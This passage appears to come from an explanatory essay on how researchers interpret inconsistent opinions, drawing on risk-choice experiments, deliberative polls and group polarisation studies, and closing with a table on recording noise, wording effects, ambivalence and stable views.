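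Other people break the rules on purpose. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the reversed rules, which might make the sensible rules look good by comparison, and let everyone revise all their choices. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it.

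They had picked gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both gambles have the same chance of paying €30, but one is slightly better because it pays €9 a little more often and nothing a little less often. However, anyone who takes the better gamble has a one in five chance of winning nothing when the other would have paid €30. The most they could miss out on by taking the worse gamble is €21, so someone who hates regret might choose it knowingly.

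The findings of these experiments differ less than their headline figures suggest. Each team chose its own gambles, so the share of violations that people regard as mistakes depends largely on which conflicts they were shown. None of the shares applies directly to opinions on welfare or taxes, where good reasons for an apparent inconsistency are easier to find than in a lottery. But the experiments show that a substantial number of people will leave a conflict unresolved after being told about it.

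### What reflection and discussion change

Ruth might need more than a screen with two answers to work out what she thinks. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information. Researchers interview a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. The participants read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts from different sides, and answer the original questions again. At the first British deliberative poll, on crime in 1994, the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%.

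A search for tightly linked labels might be a reasonable shortcut to the opinions people would reach on reflection, if reflection made their opinions fit together more tightly. Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Nick Allum tested that premise in 2005 with British deliberative polls, comparing how strongly people's answers to related questions went together before and after a weekend of discussion. The links grew stronger on some subjects but not consistently, so thinking harder about an issue doesn't reliably make people's opinions fit together better. Reflection could even weaken a link, since somebody who arrives believing that one must choose between prison and prevention may go home in favour of both.

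Discussion may produce a different kind of order, in which people agree on what a dispute is about without necessarily agreeing on the answer. In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean studied how people in deliberative polls ranked several policies. After the discussions, more of the rankings fitted a common line, along which the policies could be arranged so that each person had a favourite point and liked policies less the further they lay from it. The effect was strongest on issues that had received little public attention. A search might find that line, but not where on it Ruth would end up.

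Group discussion can also push people toward more extreme views. In 2005 Cass Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade asked people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and from conservative Colorado Springs to discuss three political issues with others from their own city. Views in both cities' groups became more extreme, even in the answers people gave privately afterwards, and disagreement within the groups shrank. Deliberative polls reduce this danger by mixing people with different views and using moderators, though they can't remove it.

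### Discovery, learning or pressure

When Ruth accepts a correction, she may have realized what she thought all along, learned something that changed her mind, or given in to the interviewer. The search recovered an opinion she already had only in the first case. In the second, she had a good reason to change her opinion, but the change came from the new information.

She may also have formed the opinion by accepting it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking for a preference is itself an intervention. They cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preference had been weak or uncertain. A coherence search is most likely to change weak or uncertain opinions, and acceptance is least informative for those.

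People's own explanations for revising their choices help only a little. For 45.7% of revisions, the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study said they had made a mistake at first. For another 38.4%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both explanations as support for the rules because, they argue, deliberation had helped the students understand their preferences. But the second explanation could equally describe a preference that the experiment created.

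A better approach is to use evidence that the correction could not have influenced. The researcher can set aside some of Ruth's earliest answers and see whether her corrected view predicts them better than her original view did. If it does, she probably held the corrected view before anyone suggested it. To separate learning from pressure, the researcher could randomly assign people to get the briefing material alone, the briefing and a discussion, or neither. If the briefing alone produces most of the change, people were mainly learning. If a change appears only after discussion, it may come from a good argument or from a wish to fit in. The researcher should then ask again in private weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

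The same question arises when people's choices change over time without any correction. Keswani and colleagues found that the further apart two sessions were, the less similar the patterns in a person's choices were. Pure noise would not increase with the time between sessions. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown bored and taken a shortcut, and their choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues therefore leave open whether an AI system should follow the earlier answers, the later ones, or neither.

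### What to record

After these tests, the researcher should know more about why each answer looked inconsistent, and different causes call for different records. A strict contradiction, such as the one in Ruth's budget answers, needs a decision from her. If she won't make one, the record should keep the contradiction and mark it. In the other cases, the researcher can record something without forcing her to choose:

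| Diagnosis | Typical evidence | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One answer clearly dominates when the question is repeated | The average over repeated or closely related questions |
| Wording | The answer moves with the phrasing | The range of answers, with the wording that produced each |
| Ambivalence | Both answers recur, and the person gives reasons for each | The probability of each answer |
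| No opinion | The person declines when allowed to and has little to say | Nothing |
| Unusual but stable view | The same answer returns every time, though few people combine it with the others | The answer as given |
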